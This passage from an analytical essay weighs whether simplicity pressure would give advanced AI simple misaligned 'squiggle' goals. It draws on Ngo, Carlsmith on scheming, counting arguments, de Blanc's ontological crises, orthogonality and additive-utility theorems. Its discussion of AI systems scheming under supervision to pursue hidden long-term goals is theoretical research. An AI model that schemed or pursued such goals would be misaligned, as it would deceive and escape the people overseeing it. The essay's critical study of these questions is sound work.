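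Ngo instead counts everything the system needs in order to use a concept. Otherwise, he argued, every concept with its own neuron would be equally simple. But if the AI needs all of that for its beliefs anyway, then making any one of these concepts a goal adds roughly the same amount of complexity. Honesty is complex and squiggles are simple by Ngo's count, but the AI can't remove the complexity of honesty by changing its goals. It would have to stop understanding honesty, which would make it less intelligent.

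A defender of the hypothesis can correctly say that a tiny pressure toward simplicity is enough if nothing opposes it. The question is then whether anything does oppose it during training.

### Computing time

Program length and parameter counts both ignore how long a computation takes. A short program could count the squiggles in every cubic nanometre of our lightcone, but running it would be infeasible. A real agent would estimate instead of counting, but estimating how an action will affect distant galaxies is still much harder than checking whether the person who asked a question got a correct answer. If an AI were under pressure to save computing time, that pressure would tend to favour local, easily checked goals, which are nearly the opposite of the broadly-scoped goals in Ngo's premise.

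A squiggle maximizer under human supervision also has to do extra reasoning. Each time someone asks it to fix a spreadsheet, it has to work out that doing so will eventually help it make squiggles, a step that an AI whose goal is to fix spreadsheets can skip. Carlsmith suggests that this reasoning might take additional parameters as well as additional time, in which case a model with a simpler goal could be more complicated overall. Hubinger's toy analysis excludes this possibility by assumption, because it adds up the complexity of the world model, the planning procedure and the goal, and lets only the goal vary.

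### Counting goals

Another way to get a prior over goals (a probability for each goal before looking at the evidence) is to count them. The reasoning is that an AI might end up with any of an enormous number of goals, and only a few are acceptable, so it will probably end up with an unacceptable one.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody of the counting argument. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Astronomically many functions fit those examples, and nearly all of them give wrong answers on other pairs. The counting argument therefore implies that the network should fail on new sums, yet trained networks do generalize. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known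 reason to favour any. They also suspect that simplicity arguments are circular. If "simple" means "having a short description", and an efficient language gives short descriptions to likely things, then calling a goal simple is another way of calling it likely.

Several people replied that the parody should count the programs or parameter settings that produce each function, rather than the functions themselves. Simple functions can be produced in many more ways. Suppose every program is exactly 1,000 bits long. A function that needs only 300 bits leaves 700 free to take any value, so 2⁷⁰⁰ programs compute it. A function that needs 310 bits leaves 690 free, so 1/1,024 as many programs compute it. A network that memorized its 992 sums would use most of its space on the list, while one that learned to add would leave much of it free. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network learns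 to add. One commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin" for this reason. The commenter granted that computing time gives some evidence against deception, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but thought this evidence might be infinitesimal.

I think the reply repairs the counting argument, but the repaired version gives less help to squiggles than one might expect.

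Even if a prior halves a goal's probability with each extra bit, the simplest goal can be less likely than the longer goals combined. Suppose one goal takes 20 bits and 5,000 others take 30 bits each. Each longer goal is 1,024 times less likely than the short one, but together they are almost five times more likely. So such a prior could make it very probable that an AI's goal is misaligned while making any particular squiggle improbable.

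*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, asks what one should count. It starts from Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius as its midpoint, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint anywhere in the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is generated, and the post argues that the same is true of the goals of a future AI.

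A commenter there proposed writing value functions as strings of bits and drawing one at random, with shorter strings more likely. He would bet at odds of 999,999 to 1 against any such AI devoting itself to making anime cat-girls. The post's author mostly agreed about the bet but answered that there is no privileged way to encode value functions, which is the problem of languages A and B again. The author added that most of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce legless blobs of brain, yet evolution had little trouble producing legs. Similarly, the process that selects among possible goals can overwhelm a prior over them.

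Belrose and Pope also doubt whether an AI has a goal that anyone could measure. They think that talk of goals summarizes patterns of behaviour, and that networks are unlikely to have a separate slot that holds the goal. If so, the length of a goal's description is a property of the summary, and pressure on the network's parameters needn't shorten it. Carlsmith replied that people do seem to act on goals they explicitly represent, as when someone buys a plane ticket because she wants to go to New York. An AI that plans as well as she does might have goals in the same sense, and it would then make sense to ask how large they are.

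### The simplest goal of all

If simplicity were the only thing that shaped an AI's goals, the AI would end up indifferent between all outcomes instead of pursuing squiggles. The simplest utility function gives every outcome the same number, such as zero. As a program, it is just "return 0". It requires no concepts, hardly any parameters and almost no computing time, so it is simpler than every squiggle goal on all four measures, except in a language designed to make that program long. An agent with this utility function has no reason to choose one action over another. The walker with the umbrella, for example, would value staying dry and getting soaked equally.

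This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because an indifferent AI would be useless and no developer would keep it. But it means that simplicity alone can't lead to squiggles. The need for a useful AI must also rule out the simplest goals, and the prediction then depends on how complex a goal has to be for the AI to be useful.

A very weak requirement for what counts as a goal would be that the AI prefer some outcomes to others. Wanting one particular memory cell to contain a 1 would meet this requirement. The AI could achieve that goal at once, and it might put some effort into protecting the cell, but it would have no reason to fill the universe with copies of it.

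If a goal only has to produce good performance in training, several kinds of goal qualify. Carlsmith compares the goal the trainers specified with the simplest unintended goal that happens to earn full reward, the simplest version of wanting reward itself, and the simplest goal that would motivate scheming. The specified goal needn't be the most complicated of these. Hubinger and colleagues have suggested that minimizing the error in predicting the next token is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. If they are right, pressure towards simplicity could give a model trained on that task the goal its trainers specified.

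Squiggles become a serious candidate for the simplest goal if the goal must be ambitious enough to make scheming worthwhile. That requirement excludes indifference and the memory cell but allows any large, long-term aim. Carlsmith's example is maximizing hydrogen. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, and the path it took made no difference, an AI trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. He is sceptical of such predictions and notes that in the usual stories about scheming, the AI's goal is closer to its training, such as getting gold things for all time. Concepts that were important in training may also be easier to turn into goals. He remarks that hydrogen probably doesn't strike humans as a simple concept, whereas "threat" does, because threats mattered much more to our ancestors.

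If an AI simplifies its goals by reflecting on them, its earlier values might also limit how simple those goals become. Ngo's model for this is the hedonic utilitarian, who reduces all of morality to pleasure. She gives up a great deal for simplicity, but doesn't go on to conclude that nothing matters. Where an AI would stop depends on how much of its earlier values it insists on keeping, and a preference for simplicity doesn't determine that.

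### What a precise version would need

Ngo writes that it is hard in general to say much about which goals superintelligences would find simpler to represent, and he offers decomposability and broad scope only as properties that seem likely to go along with simplicity. He later switches from compression to systematicity, which he describes as measuring the simplicity of representations weighted by how fundamental they are to the agent's world model, but he gives no way of calculating the weights.

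A testable version of the hypothesis would have to specify the language or resource used to measure a goal's simplicity. It would also have to specify whether to count the whole concept or only the pointer to it, since honesty takes up to a million parameters on Carlsmith's first estimate and a few dozen on his second. It would need a lower limit on how simple goals become, and a way to weigh simplicity against everything else that training or reflection selects for, so that we could calculate how much reward an AI would give up to save fifty parameters.

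## Do goals become simpler when beliefs do?

Ngo's evidence for compression is mostly about beliefs, which have to fit the world. A cook who believes that water boils at 80°C will make worse predictions than one who knows better, and will eventually notice. But if she wants to serve soup every night, nothing that happens in the kitchen can prove that wish mistaken, and learning the physics of boiling gives her no reason to want something simpler. So a critic can accept that intelligence compresses beliefs and still deny that it compresses goals.

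### The same goal in fewer bits

The LessWrong commenter sunwillrise developed this objection at length while arguing with Ngo under the original essay and its first sequel. Suppose an AI becomes more intelligent and replaces its world model with a better one. Let f map each goal in the old world model to the corresponding goal in the new one, so that an AI that had the goal g now has the goal f(g). Sunwillrise granted that f(g) takes fewer bits to identify in the new world model than g took in the old one and, for the sake of argument, that the process never gets stuck partway.

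The objection is that none of this shows that the goal itself has become simpler. One can check by finding the old goals that f would turn into f(g), called its preimage. The commenter expects to find roughly g. If so, the description is shorter because the AI's world model is richer, and the AI still wants what it wanted before.

In the commenter's example, an AI chooses among the integers from 1 to 10, and its goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. It then becomes more intelligent and acquires the concept of evenness, so its goal becomes "choose an even number". The old AI might have stored its goal as ten binary digits, one for each number. If the new AI has 16 concepts available and "even" is one of them, it needs only four digits. Only the description has become shorter, since the same five choices satisfy the goal before and after.

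Under the squiggle maximizer hypothesis, an AI will end up with a goal that is simple compared with the other goals it could have had. This is a different sense of simplicity, because f only gives the AI a shorter way to write the goal it already has. The AI doesn't search through the possible goals and pick the shortest.

The example becomes harder if someone adds the numbers from 11 to 20. The number 12 is even, but it wasn't on the original list. To keep its old goal exactly, the AI would have to store "an even number no greater than 10", which takes more bits than "an even number". If it stored only the shorter description, its goal would change, but its choices among the numbers 1 to 10 would not reveal the change. The commenter's argument works well for cases the old world model covered, but it doesn't settle what the AI should want in new ones.

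Experience with people and animals mostly favours the commenter, who asked whether Ngo's moral goals were simpler now than when he was a child. The commenter said that every gain in wisdom had left them with a deeper appreciation of complexity. The reader who had raised the example of differential calculus said that a dog's goals seem more complex than a paramecium's, and that Terence Tao wants to prove theorems whose statements the reader can't even understand. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, since evolution shaped animals' goals along with their intelligence, but it gives no sign of a general trend towards simple goals.

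### Are goals a kind of belief?

Ngo first replies that goals and beliefs are hard to tell apart. If someone wants Y because it helps her get X, her desire for Y is roughly equivalent to a belief that "achieving Y would be good for X". Ngo thinks terminal goals work in much the same way. Someone who wants X for its own sake is in effect deeply convinced that X is good to bring about, though she seldom examines what she means by "good". He doubts that a mind stores its goals separately from its world model, and pictures it instead as a collection of worldviews that each contain both factual and evaluative claims. If so, pressure to simplify a mind's representations would act on its goals as well as its beliefs.

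A belief can lead to much the same behavior as a goal. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip that humans make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips. While the offer stands, someone who believes it behaves much like an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake.

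But if the aliens turn out to be lying, the person stops making paperclips because her belief was false, while the agent keeps making them. Evidence can't correct a terminal goal, even one that has the form of a belief. This matters because the main argument for compressing beliefs was about prediction. A wrong model of a biased coin needs extra bits to encode each surprise, but no sequence of heads and tails can create a similar penalty for wanting paperclips.

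Ngo's second reply gives a reason for goals to become simpler that doesn't depend on prediction. An agent with many conflicting goals, and no easy way to decide between them, will struggle to act coherently. An agent that pursues its goals hard will also seek out edge cases, where its existing categories don't clearly apply. For example, an AI that values trees and learns to engineer plants has to decide whether a ten-metre fern counts as a tree, or a trunk that grows in a tank and never has leaves. It could settle each case arbitrarily, but its concept of a tree would then become a long list of separate decisions. Looking for a principle that covers all the cases would mean simplifying its goals.

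Ngo sees the same thing in moral philosophy, where thought experiments keep producing awkward cases. Some philosophers respond by complicating their theories, which he thinks is especially common among deontologists, who judge actions by rules and duties. Others keep the theory simple and accept its counterintuitive results, as utilitarians often do.

This is a better reason to expect some simplification, but agents can be coherent without being simple. A utility function with ten thousand terms ranks outcomes as consistently as one with a single term. An agent can also handle edge cases without a short principle. A neural network that has learned to recognize trees will score any picture, including those unlike its training data, by a rule nobody could write down in one line. Ngo's reply therefore shows that an intelligent agent needs a way to extend its goals to new cases. To show that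 the extension will be simple, he would also need to argue that simple extensions work better for the agent in some way other than being more accurate.

### Goals that don't survive translation

In his third reply, Ngo questions the map f. His example is a person who wants to reach the edge of the earth and then learns that the earth is round. To describe a world that has an edge, she now has to suppose that the laws of physics are wrong, the photographs from space are fake and a massive conspiracy runs the government. In effect, she has to maintain a second world model for the sake of a single goal. Ngo claims that whatever pushes her to simplify her world model also pushes her to drop this second model and adapt the goal. She might decide that the natural replacement is going into space, reaching the poles or pushing back the frontiers of human exploration.

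The goal may also remain possible but become messy. Suppose someone values air, believing it is a basic substance, and then learns that it is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. She could value that mixture, but then she has to decide whether it still counts if the proportions are slightly off, or if the pressure or temperature is very different. Answering these questions makes the goal complex, so she might switch to valuing gas in general. If she later adopts a world model in which "gas" is a messy concept too, she will face the same choice again.

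Ngo first framed the disagreement as whether f is invertible, meaning that one can always recover the old goal from the new one. He didn't think f could be invertible and also lead to simple goals. The commenter answered that f need not be invertible, because a more intelligent agent may realize that two things it used to distinguish are the same on a deeper level. The new world model would also allow goals that could not be expressed in the old one. Some of these would be very short, but the commenter saw no reason for short ones to be favoured, since an agent can draw new distinctions inside a complicated goal as easily as inside a simple one. The commenter still expected that translating a goal back would give nearly the original. Ngo did not, and called this a substantive disagreement.

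They differ in how much is lost when different goals merge. If "choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10" and "choose twice a number from 1 to 5" both become "choose an even number", nothing important is lost. But suppose one believer in a flat earth wants to reach its edge and another wants to touch the dome of the sky. If both decide they should go into space, translating that goal back into flat-earth terms gives two quite different goals, so neither person's original can be recovered from it.

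The flat-earth example is persuasive partly because people usually have a further reason for wanting to reach the edge. An explorer who wanted adventure can look for it elsewhere once she learns there is no edge, so her terminal goal hasn't changed. If she wanted to stand at the edge for its own sake, every outcome she now believes possible is equally worthless by that standard, so the goal gives her no reason to go into space instead. Something else in her has to choose the replacement, and Ngo's argument works only if that something favours simplicity.

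### De Blanc's corridor

Work on this problem predates the squiggle argument. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), studied agents whose utility functions refer to things in a world model that they later replace. In one example, an agent that models the world with classical physics tries to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that may not include atoms at all, it can no longer score outcomes. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

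An agent could avoid the crisis if its utility function referred only to its own sensory inputs, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the world model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. The signals it receives are only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate them.

His own method translates states of the world instead of goals, from the new model back to the old. Let U be the utility function on the old states, and let φ map each new state s to an old one. The agent can then score s as U(φ(s)). Since the match may be uncertain, φ instead gives a probability for each old state, and the agent averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

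De Blanc finds φ for models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the agent between states with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain observations. He pairs φ with a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. The two models should be able to simulate each other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates that result back, it should get about the same answer as the new model gives directly. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁ for every action, where T₀ and T₁ are the tables of transition probabilities in the old and new models. The two models should also predict similar observations.

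De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the coin example, this is the average number of extra bits an agent needs when it uses the wrong probabilities. A computer program starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total mismatch.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It matched the new middle cell to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The translated goal is still to stand at the right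 end, as most people would expect.

The result is less tidy for a goal that de Blanc didn't try, which is to stand in the second of the four cells. With the same φ, the new second cell gets a utility of 1, the middle cell gets 0.503 and the rest get 0. The goal had one good cell and now also has one that is half as good, so a faithful translation has made it slightly more complicated. It would become simple again only if the agent rounded 0.503 to 0 or 1, and the method doesn't reward rounding.

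The method derives φ from the structure of the two models, without using the utility function. An agent that used it could therefore change its world model without favouring simple goals, which is close to what sunwillrise expects. But the demonstration is small, and de Blanc called the method ad hoc. It would take too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

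One critic of the orthogonality thesis doubts that any such method can be satisfactory, because old and new theories in real physics don't line up as neatly as two corridors. An agent could look for the translation with the least distortion, but the critic thinks the choice of how to measure distortion is more like a preference than something rationality can settle. If so, a preference for simplicity might influence the translation, but so might a preference for keeping as much of the old goal as possible.

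### Keeping the old concept

The argument about air assumes that an agent has to restate its goals in its most fundamental terms. People don't do this. A chemist who knows the composition of air still opens a window to let some in. Ngo's own argument about speed implies that an AI would keep its everyday concept of air for making quick predictions, so it could still use that concept in its goals. Carlsmith estimates that pointing to a concept the model already has may take only a few dozen parameters.

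In a later LessWrong discussion of changing world models, one commenter observed that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a course in quantum mechanics. Another replied that gaining or losing belief in an all-powerful God can change a person's goals. Both can be right. Quantum mechanics gives a new account of what paintings are made of, but the student can still recognize and enjoy them. Someone who wanted above all to please God loses the object of her goal when she stops believing that God exists.

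How often an AI would lose its goals in this second way depends on how much its concepts change. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes an extreme case, in what it calls an oversimplified story, where human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's world model. That would be a serious obstacle to giving the AI human values, but it wouldn't show that the AI's own goals were simple, since alien concepts can support complicated goals as well as simple ones.

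### A simple score on complicated features

Another reader of Ngo's essay thought it used "compressed" in two different senses. The reader described a representation as a function r that turns an observation x into a set of features, and called it compressed if only a few features are active at a time and they are still enough for predicting and acting. A goal is then a second function, U, that scores the features. The AI evaluates what it observes using the composed function U(r(x)), and the reader saw no reason why compressing r in this sense should make the composed function simple.

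A tomato-growing robot shows the difference. Its camera produces millions of numbers, which r reduces to a few features such as "ripe tomato" and "slug". The goal U adds one point for each ripe tomato and subtracts one for each slug. U is easy to write down, but r may need millions of parameters to tell a ripe tomato from a red ball in poor light. If the robot then learns to recognize unusual varieties of tomato, it still describes each scene with the same few features, but r becomes more complicated, and so does the composed function. The reader guessed that this is the normal case, and that producing a highly compressed representation usually takes a complicated function.

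Ngo's answer relied on his broad definition of a representation. The reader objected that this definition makes "dog" a complex representation, even though recognizing dogs takes intelligence and intelligence is supposed to produce compression. If a highly intelligent system represents dogs in a complex way, it isn't clear why it should represent a goal simply.

Ngo could reply that his argument only requires the parts of r that the goal uses to become simpler. That may happen when a system replaces many special cases with a general rule, as the number-choosing AI did. But in other cases, better recognition requires those parts to become more complex, so improving r can make the goal either smaller or larger. The objection shows that a few active features are no evidence that the goal built on them is simple, though it doesn't prove that goals stay complicated.

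### What is possible and what is likely

The commenter sunwillrise also appealed to the orthogonality thesis, taking it to mean that an agent's goals are independent of its factual beliefs. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made the weaker claim that possible agents could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. He adds in a footnote that this is a matter of logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Yudkowsky likewise describes the thesis as a claim that at least one suitable agent exists in the space of possible designs.

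Superintelligences with complicated goals could exist even if nearly all real ones had simple goals, just as a jockey could be two metres tall even though most jockeys are short. Ngo pointed out that if goals and beliefs were uncorrelated, a superintelligence would be as likely as a human to have goals about souls or about phlogiston, a hypothetical substance that chemists once used to explain fire. He is right that this is hard to believe. But his example only shows that intelligent agents tend to abandon goals based on confused concepts, and the goals they adopt instead might be just as complex.

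The thesis has some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom notes that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Hume's view is also compatible with complicated goals becoming simpler as an agent learns more, because it requires only that the agent have some desire in order to act.

*General purpose intelligence*, a paper that defends the orthogonality thesis, explicitly sets aside how an agent's goals might change over time. It also excludes goals so complex that an agent with them couldn't function, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or five years to check. Human values are presumably far less complex than that, so the exclusion gives no reason to expect goals as simple as squiggles.

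The paper distinguishes two ways of denying orthogonality: claiming that no superintelligence designed by humans could have certain goals, or claiming convergence, which means that all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals. The paper calls convergence very unlikely, partly because designers who foresaw it would try to prevent it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that the paper then argues only against convergence, which is a stronger claim than a critic of orthogonality needs.

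The squiggle maximizer hypothesis is a convergence claim, although it predicts a tendency towards one kind of goal, not a strict rule about all AI systems. The paper's question therefore applies to it: if designers fail to give an AI the goal they intended, why would it end up with one of a few goals instead of one of a much wider range? A changing world model alone can't explain this, because it could lead to many different goals.

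### How much of the step survives

The step from simpler beliefs to simpler goals is most defensible when a concept in an AI's goals breaks down or fails to cover a new case. The AI then has to choose how to go on, and a simple extension may be easier to find and apply than a complicated one. This is plausible for "air" and for the edge of the earth. It is much weaker than the claim that all goals become simpler when beliefs do, since the AI faces no such choice about goals whose concepts still work.

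Even where the choice arises, the new goal will probably resemble the old one. Ngo's examples end in gas and space travel, which are very different from molecular squiggles. But many small changes could add up. Suppose each new world model preserves 90% of the AI's remaining agreement with its original judgements about which outcomes are good. After twenty changes, about 12% of the agreement would be left. The AI's goals would then be very different from its original ones, but they would be simple only if most of the changes had made them simpler.

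Bostrom gives one practical reason for an agent to simplify its own goals. If part of its utility function takes a lot of memory or computation, and the agent will probably never face a situation where that part matters, the agent may do better to delete it. An AI that values trees and music might therefore discard its rules about ten-metre ferns. It would have no reason to stop valuing trees or music, because they affect its decisions every day.

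## Why goals that add up over small parts may be simple

An AI that replaces a messy goal with a tidier one could end up with any of many different goals. Ngo thinks it plausible that the simplest ones roughly resemble squiggle-maximization, partly because simple goals are likely to be linearly decomposable. An agent with such a goal can value each part of an outcome separately and add up the results, like the farmer who pays a fixed sum per basket. The value of an outcome x is then U(x) = Σ uᵢ(xᵢ), where xᵢ is its i-th part and uᵢ is the rule for scoring that part. Ngo thinks simple goals are likely to have this form because the agent can look at small parts without accounting for how they interact.

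A bridge's value doesn't add up this way, because nine tenths of a bridge isn't worth nine tenths as much as a whole one.

### Four ways of adding up

Ngo lists four kinds of parts that a goal might add up over:

- Time: U = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is the score for step t. A busker who wants as much money as possible can add up her takings hour by hour.
- Space: U = Σ u(v), where v runs over separate volumes of space. A farmer who wants the largest harvest can add up the wheat from each square metre of her field.
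- Possible worlds: U = Σ p_w u(w), where p_w is the probability of world w. The walker with the umbrella did this when he added 0.7 × 10 and 0.3 × 0.
- Features: U = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f is a feature and each w is its weight. A tenant might give a flat two points per room and subtract one for every ten minutes of commuting.

A goal can add up over possible worlds without adding up over the parts of each world. For example, a gardener who wants a different flower in every bed can judge a plan by adding up the value of each possible world, weighted by its probability, but she can't score one bed without knowing what grows in the others.

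Ngo described features as decomposable when they have fixed marginal utility (each extra unit is always worth the same), as opposed to being substitutes. A reader of his essay pointed out that perfect substitutes also have fixed marginal utility. If U = x + 2y, an extra unit of x is always worth 1 and an extra unit of y is always worth 2. Additivity doesn't require fixed marginal utility either. For example, √x + √y is additive, although each extra unit of x is worth less than the one before. Additivity only requires that the worth of more x not depend on the amount of y. Someone who wants one hot drink doesn't meet this condition, because she values coffee less once she has tea.

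### How many numbers a goal needs

A world of ten cells, each either empty or containing a squiggle, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements. A utility function with no pattern has to list a value for each arrangement. If the function adds up over the cells, ten weights are enough, one for the value of a squiggle in each cell. (The empty world can have a value of zero, because adding a constant to every outcome doesn't change their ranking.) If the function also treats all the cells alike, a single local rule is enough, such as one point for each cell that contains a squiggle and none for an empty cell.

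With 100 cells, the full list has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ entries and the additive function has 100 weights, but the local rule is unchanged. The main attraction of decomposable goals is that a rule for scoring a single cell, such as a squiggle maximizer's, doesn't get longer when the universe gets bigger.

However, additivity is responsible for only part of the saving. Suppose a function treats all the cells alike but doesn't add up over them. Only the number of squiggles can then matter, so the function needs 11 values, for 0 to 10 squiggles. Treating the cells alike therefore shortens the list about as much as adding up does:

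| What the utility function assumes | Numbers needed for 10 cells | Numbers needed for 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,024 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ |
| It treats all cells alike | 11 | 101 |
| It adds up over cells | 10 | 100 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Some goals that treat all the cells alike are very short but not additive. An example is parity, where the AI wants an even number of cells to be full. When eight cells are empty, the outcome scores 1 if the other two are both empty or both full, and 0 if only the left or only the right one is full. The two even arrangements therefore total 2, and the two odd ones total 0. An additive function must give both pairs the same total, because each cell is full once and empty once within each pair. Choosing other scores doesn't help, because an additive function can't rank both even arrangements above both odd ones.

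Parity is at least as easy to compute as a count. A machine can go along the row and flip a switch at every squiggle, which takes one bit of memory, while keeping a count of up to ten takes four bits. Like parity, "at least one cell is full" and "every cell is full" have short descriptions but are not additive. Conversely, an additive function with ten million unrelated weights has no short description.

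Ngo claimed only that decomposability is highly correlated with simplicity, so a few counterexamples don't refute him. But the ten-cell count supports his argument less than it first appears to, because it compares additive goals with patternless ones, which nobody expects an AI to have. For his argument to work, additive goals must stand out for their simplicity even among goals with short descriptions.

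### Easier to pursue

But parity is harder to pursue in practice. To find out whether a galaxy contains an even number of squiggles, an AI would have to know about every cell, and a single mistake would reverse the answer. An AI that gets one point per squiggle can improve one cell without knowing anything about the rest, and if it makes a mistake, it loses only one point. This suggests a different argument for decomposable goals, that they are easy to pursue even when they aren't the shortest to state.

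*Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* calls additive utilities "computationally very attractive". Abel and Ho (2026) make a similar point in *The syntax and semantics of goals* about the rewards that researchers use to train AI systems. Much of the history of these rewards has to do with how easily algorithms can use them, and little to do with which goals they can express. One of Ngo's readers mentioned research in economics that traces a weaker kind of separability to people's limited mental resources. For example, a household might first divide its budget between food, clothes and heating, and then choose within each group. This supports the idea that limited minds benefit from splitting up their goals, but the parts here are large categories such as food.

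Even when a goal adds up perfectly, the benefit is limited because an agent may not be able to plan for each part separately. In an example from Abel and Ho, a rat could want a large yellow cheese and a small blue one, or the large yellow cheese and a small pink one, and the best route is different in each case. If the rat wants all three cheeses and averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. It has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. Similarly, a squiggle maximizer with limited nickel can score its cells separately but can't plan them separately, because nickel it uses in one cell isn't available for the next.

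### When preferences have an additive form

Economists have worked out which preferences an additive function can represent. The main condition is preferential independence. A group of components is preferentially independent if an agent's ranking of outcomes that differ only in that group doesn't depend on the other components. A diner who prefers fish to beef with white wine, but beef to fish with red, violates this condition.

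The best-known theorem is by the economist Gerard Debreu. It assumes that the agent can rank all outcomes consistently, that every component can vary continuously (like weight or temperature), that small changes in an outcome never cause a jump in its ranking, and that at least three of the components matter to the agent. Then an additive utility function represents the agent's preferences exactly when every group of components is preferentially independent. This function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu 2013, first published in 1960) uses a single geometric result about three families of parallel lines in a plane to handle both this case and two kinds of choice involving chance.

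Three components are needed because independence is a weak condition when there are only two. Anyone who always wants more of both goods satisfies it, however the goods interact, so the two-component case needs a further condition. A goal can also be additive even if it isn't written as a sum. For example, a farmer who ranks rectangular fields by length times width would get the same ranking from log(length) + log(width).

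The ten cells don't satisfy Debreu's assumptions, because a cell can't be 40% full. For yes-or-no components, theorists use cancellation conditions, which generalize the argument against parity. If two lists of outcomes contain the same cell contents in a different arrangement, the outcomes in one list can't all be better than their counterparts in the other. In *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, Wakker (1988) generalized Debreu's theorem and argued that an algebraic approach is better than the more common one based on continuity. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* covers cases where only some components are "solvable", meaning that an agent can adjust them to make up exactly for changes elsewhere. The classical results need only two or three solvable components, depending on which other conditions hold.

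These theorems don't establish whether an AI's preferences would be independent in this way, but they do show what such an AI would have to ignore. If its goal added up over small volumes of space, it couldn't care about variety or about whether two friends live near each other, and it couldn't value a new well less because the village already had one. Much of what people value depends on relations like these, so their goals mostly aren't additive. Additivity also doesn't imply that the parts are small or that they all have the same scoring rule.

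### Risk aversion and possible worlds

Adding over possible worlds is the best-supported kind of decomposability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), the agent ranks gambles by expected utility, a sum over possible worlds. Many people regard these conditions as requirements of rationality, so they may expect a superintelligence to meet them.

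Ngo suggested that an agent's goals might fail to add up over possible worlds because the agent is averse to risk. A reader corrected him with a short calculation. Suppose an agent's utility for x dollars is √x, and someone offers it even odds of 0 or 100 dollars. The expected utility is ½ × √0 + ½ × √100 = 5. Since √25 is also 5, the agent values the gamble the same as a certain 25 dollars, half the gamble's average payout of 50 dollars. The agent is quite averse to risk, yet it still values the gamble by adding up probability-weighted utilities over the two possible worlds.

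Some other theories of risk, including one by the philosopher Lara Buchak, don't add up value separately over each world. In her theory, an agent can value each dollar equally but give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case. If it squares that chance, the same gamble is worth 0 + (½)² × 100 = 25. The price is the same as before, but the weight of each world now depends on how it ranks among the others, so the agent can't evaluate the worlds separately.

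The square root does break additivity over space and time, because the value of each squiggle then depends on how many others there are. If an AI's utility is the square root of the total number of squiggles, the first squiggle adds 1 and the hundredth adds about 0.05. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a general version for goals that add up over time. They considered the discounted total of an agent's rewards, in which a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. If γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all possible histories in the same order, then one total equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. No standard risk-averse function, such as the logarithm, has that form, so a designer can't make a risk-neutral goal risk-averse by changing the reward for each step. There are exceptions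 when considering only the histories that are possible in a particular environment, but the designer then has to know that environment in detail.

### Goals that no per-step reward can express

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards, and the standard aim is to maximize their expected total. Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which states that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing such a total. If it held without restriction, every goal could be expressed as a sum of rewards over time.

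*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) showed that Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step, can't express every task. In one example, which is another case of parity, an agent passes through two states and should take a certain action in exactly one of them.

A night guard could face the same task if he passes the front door and then the back door, and his employer wants him to lock exactly one. The employer pays him f for locking the front door and f′ for leaving it open, and b and b′ for the same choices at the back. Locking only the front door pays f + b′, and locking only the back door pays f′ + b. Locking both pays f + b, and locking neither pays f′ + b′. The two acceptable routines pay f + f′ + b + b′ in total, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The employer therefore can't choose payments that make both acceptable routines pay more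 than both of the others.

Another example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever one it picks. If the robot's state is only its position, the reward for moving left can't depend on whether it moved left before, so no Markov reward makes the four acceptable behaviours (always left, always right, always up and always down) better than all the others.

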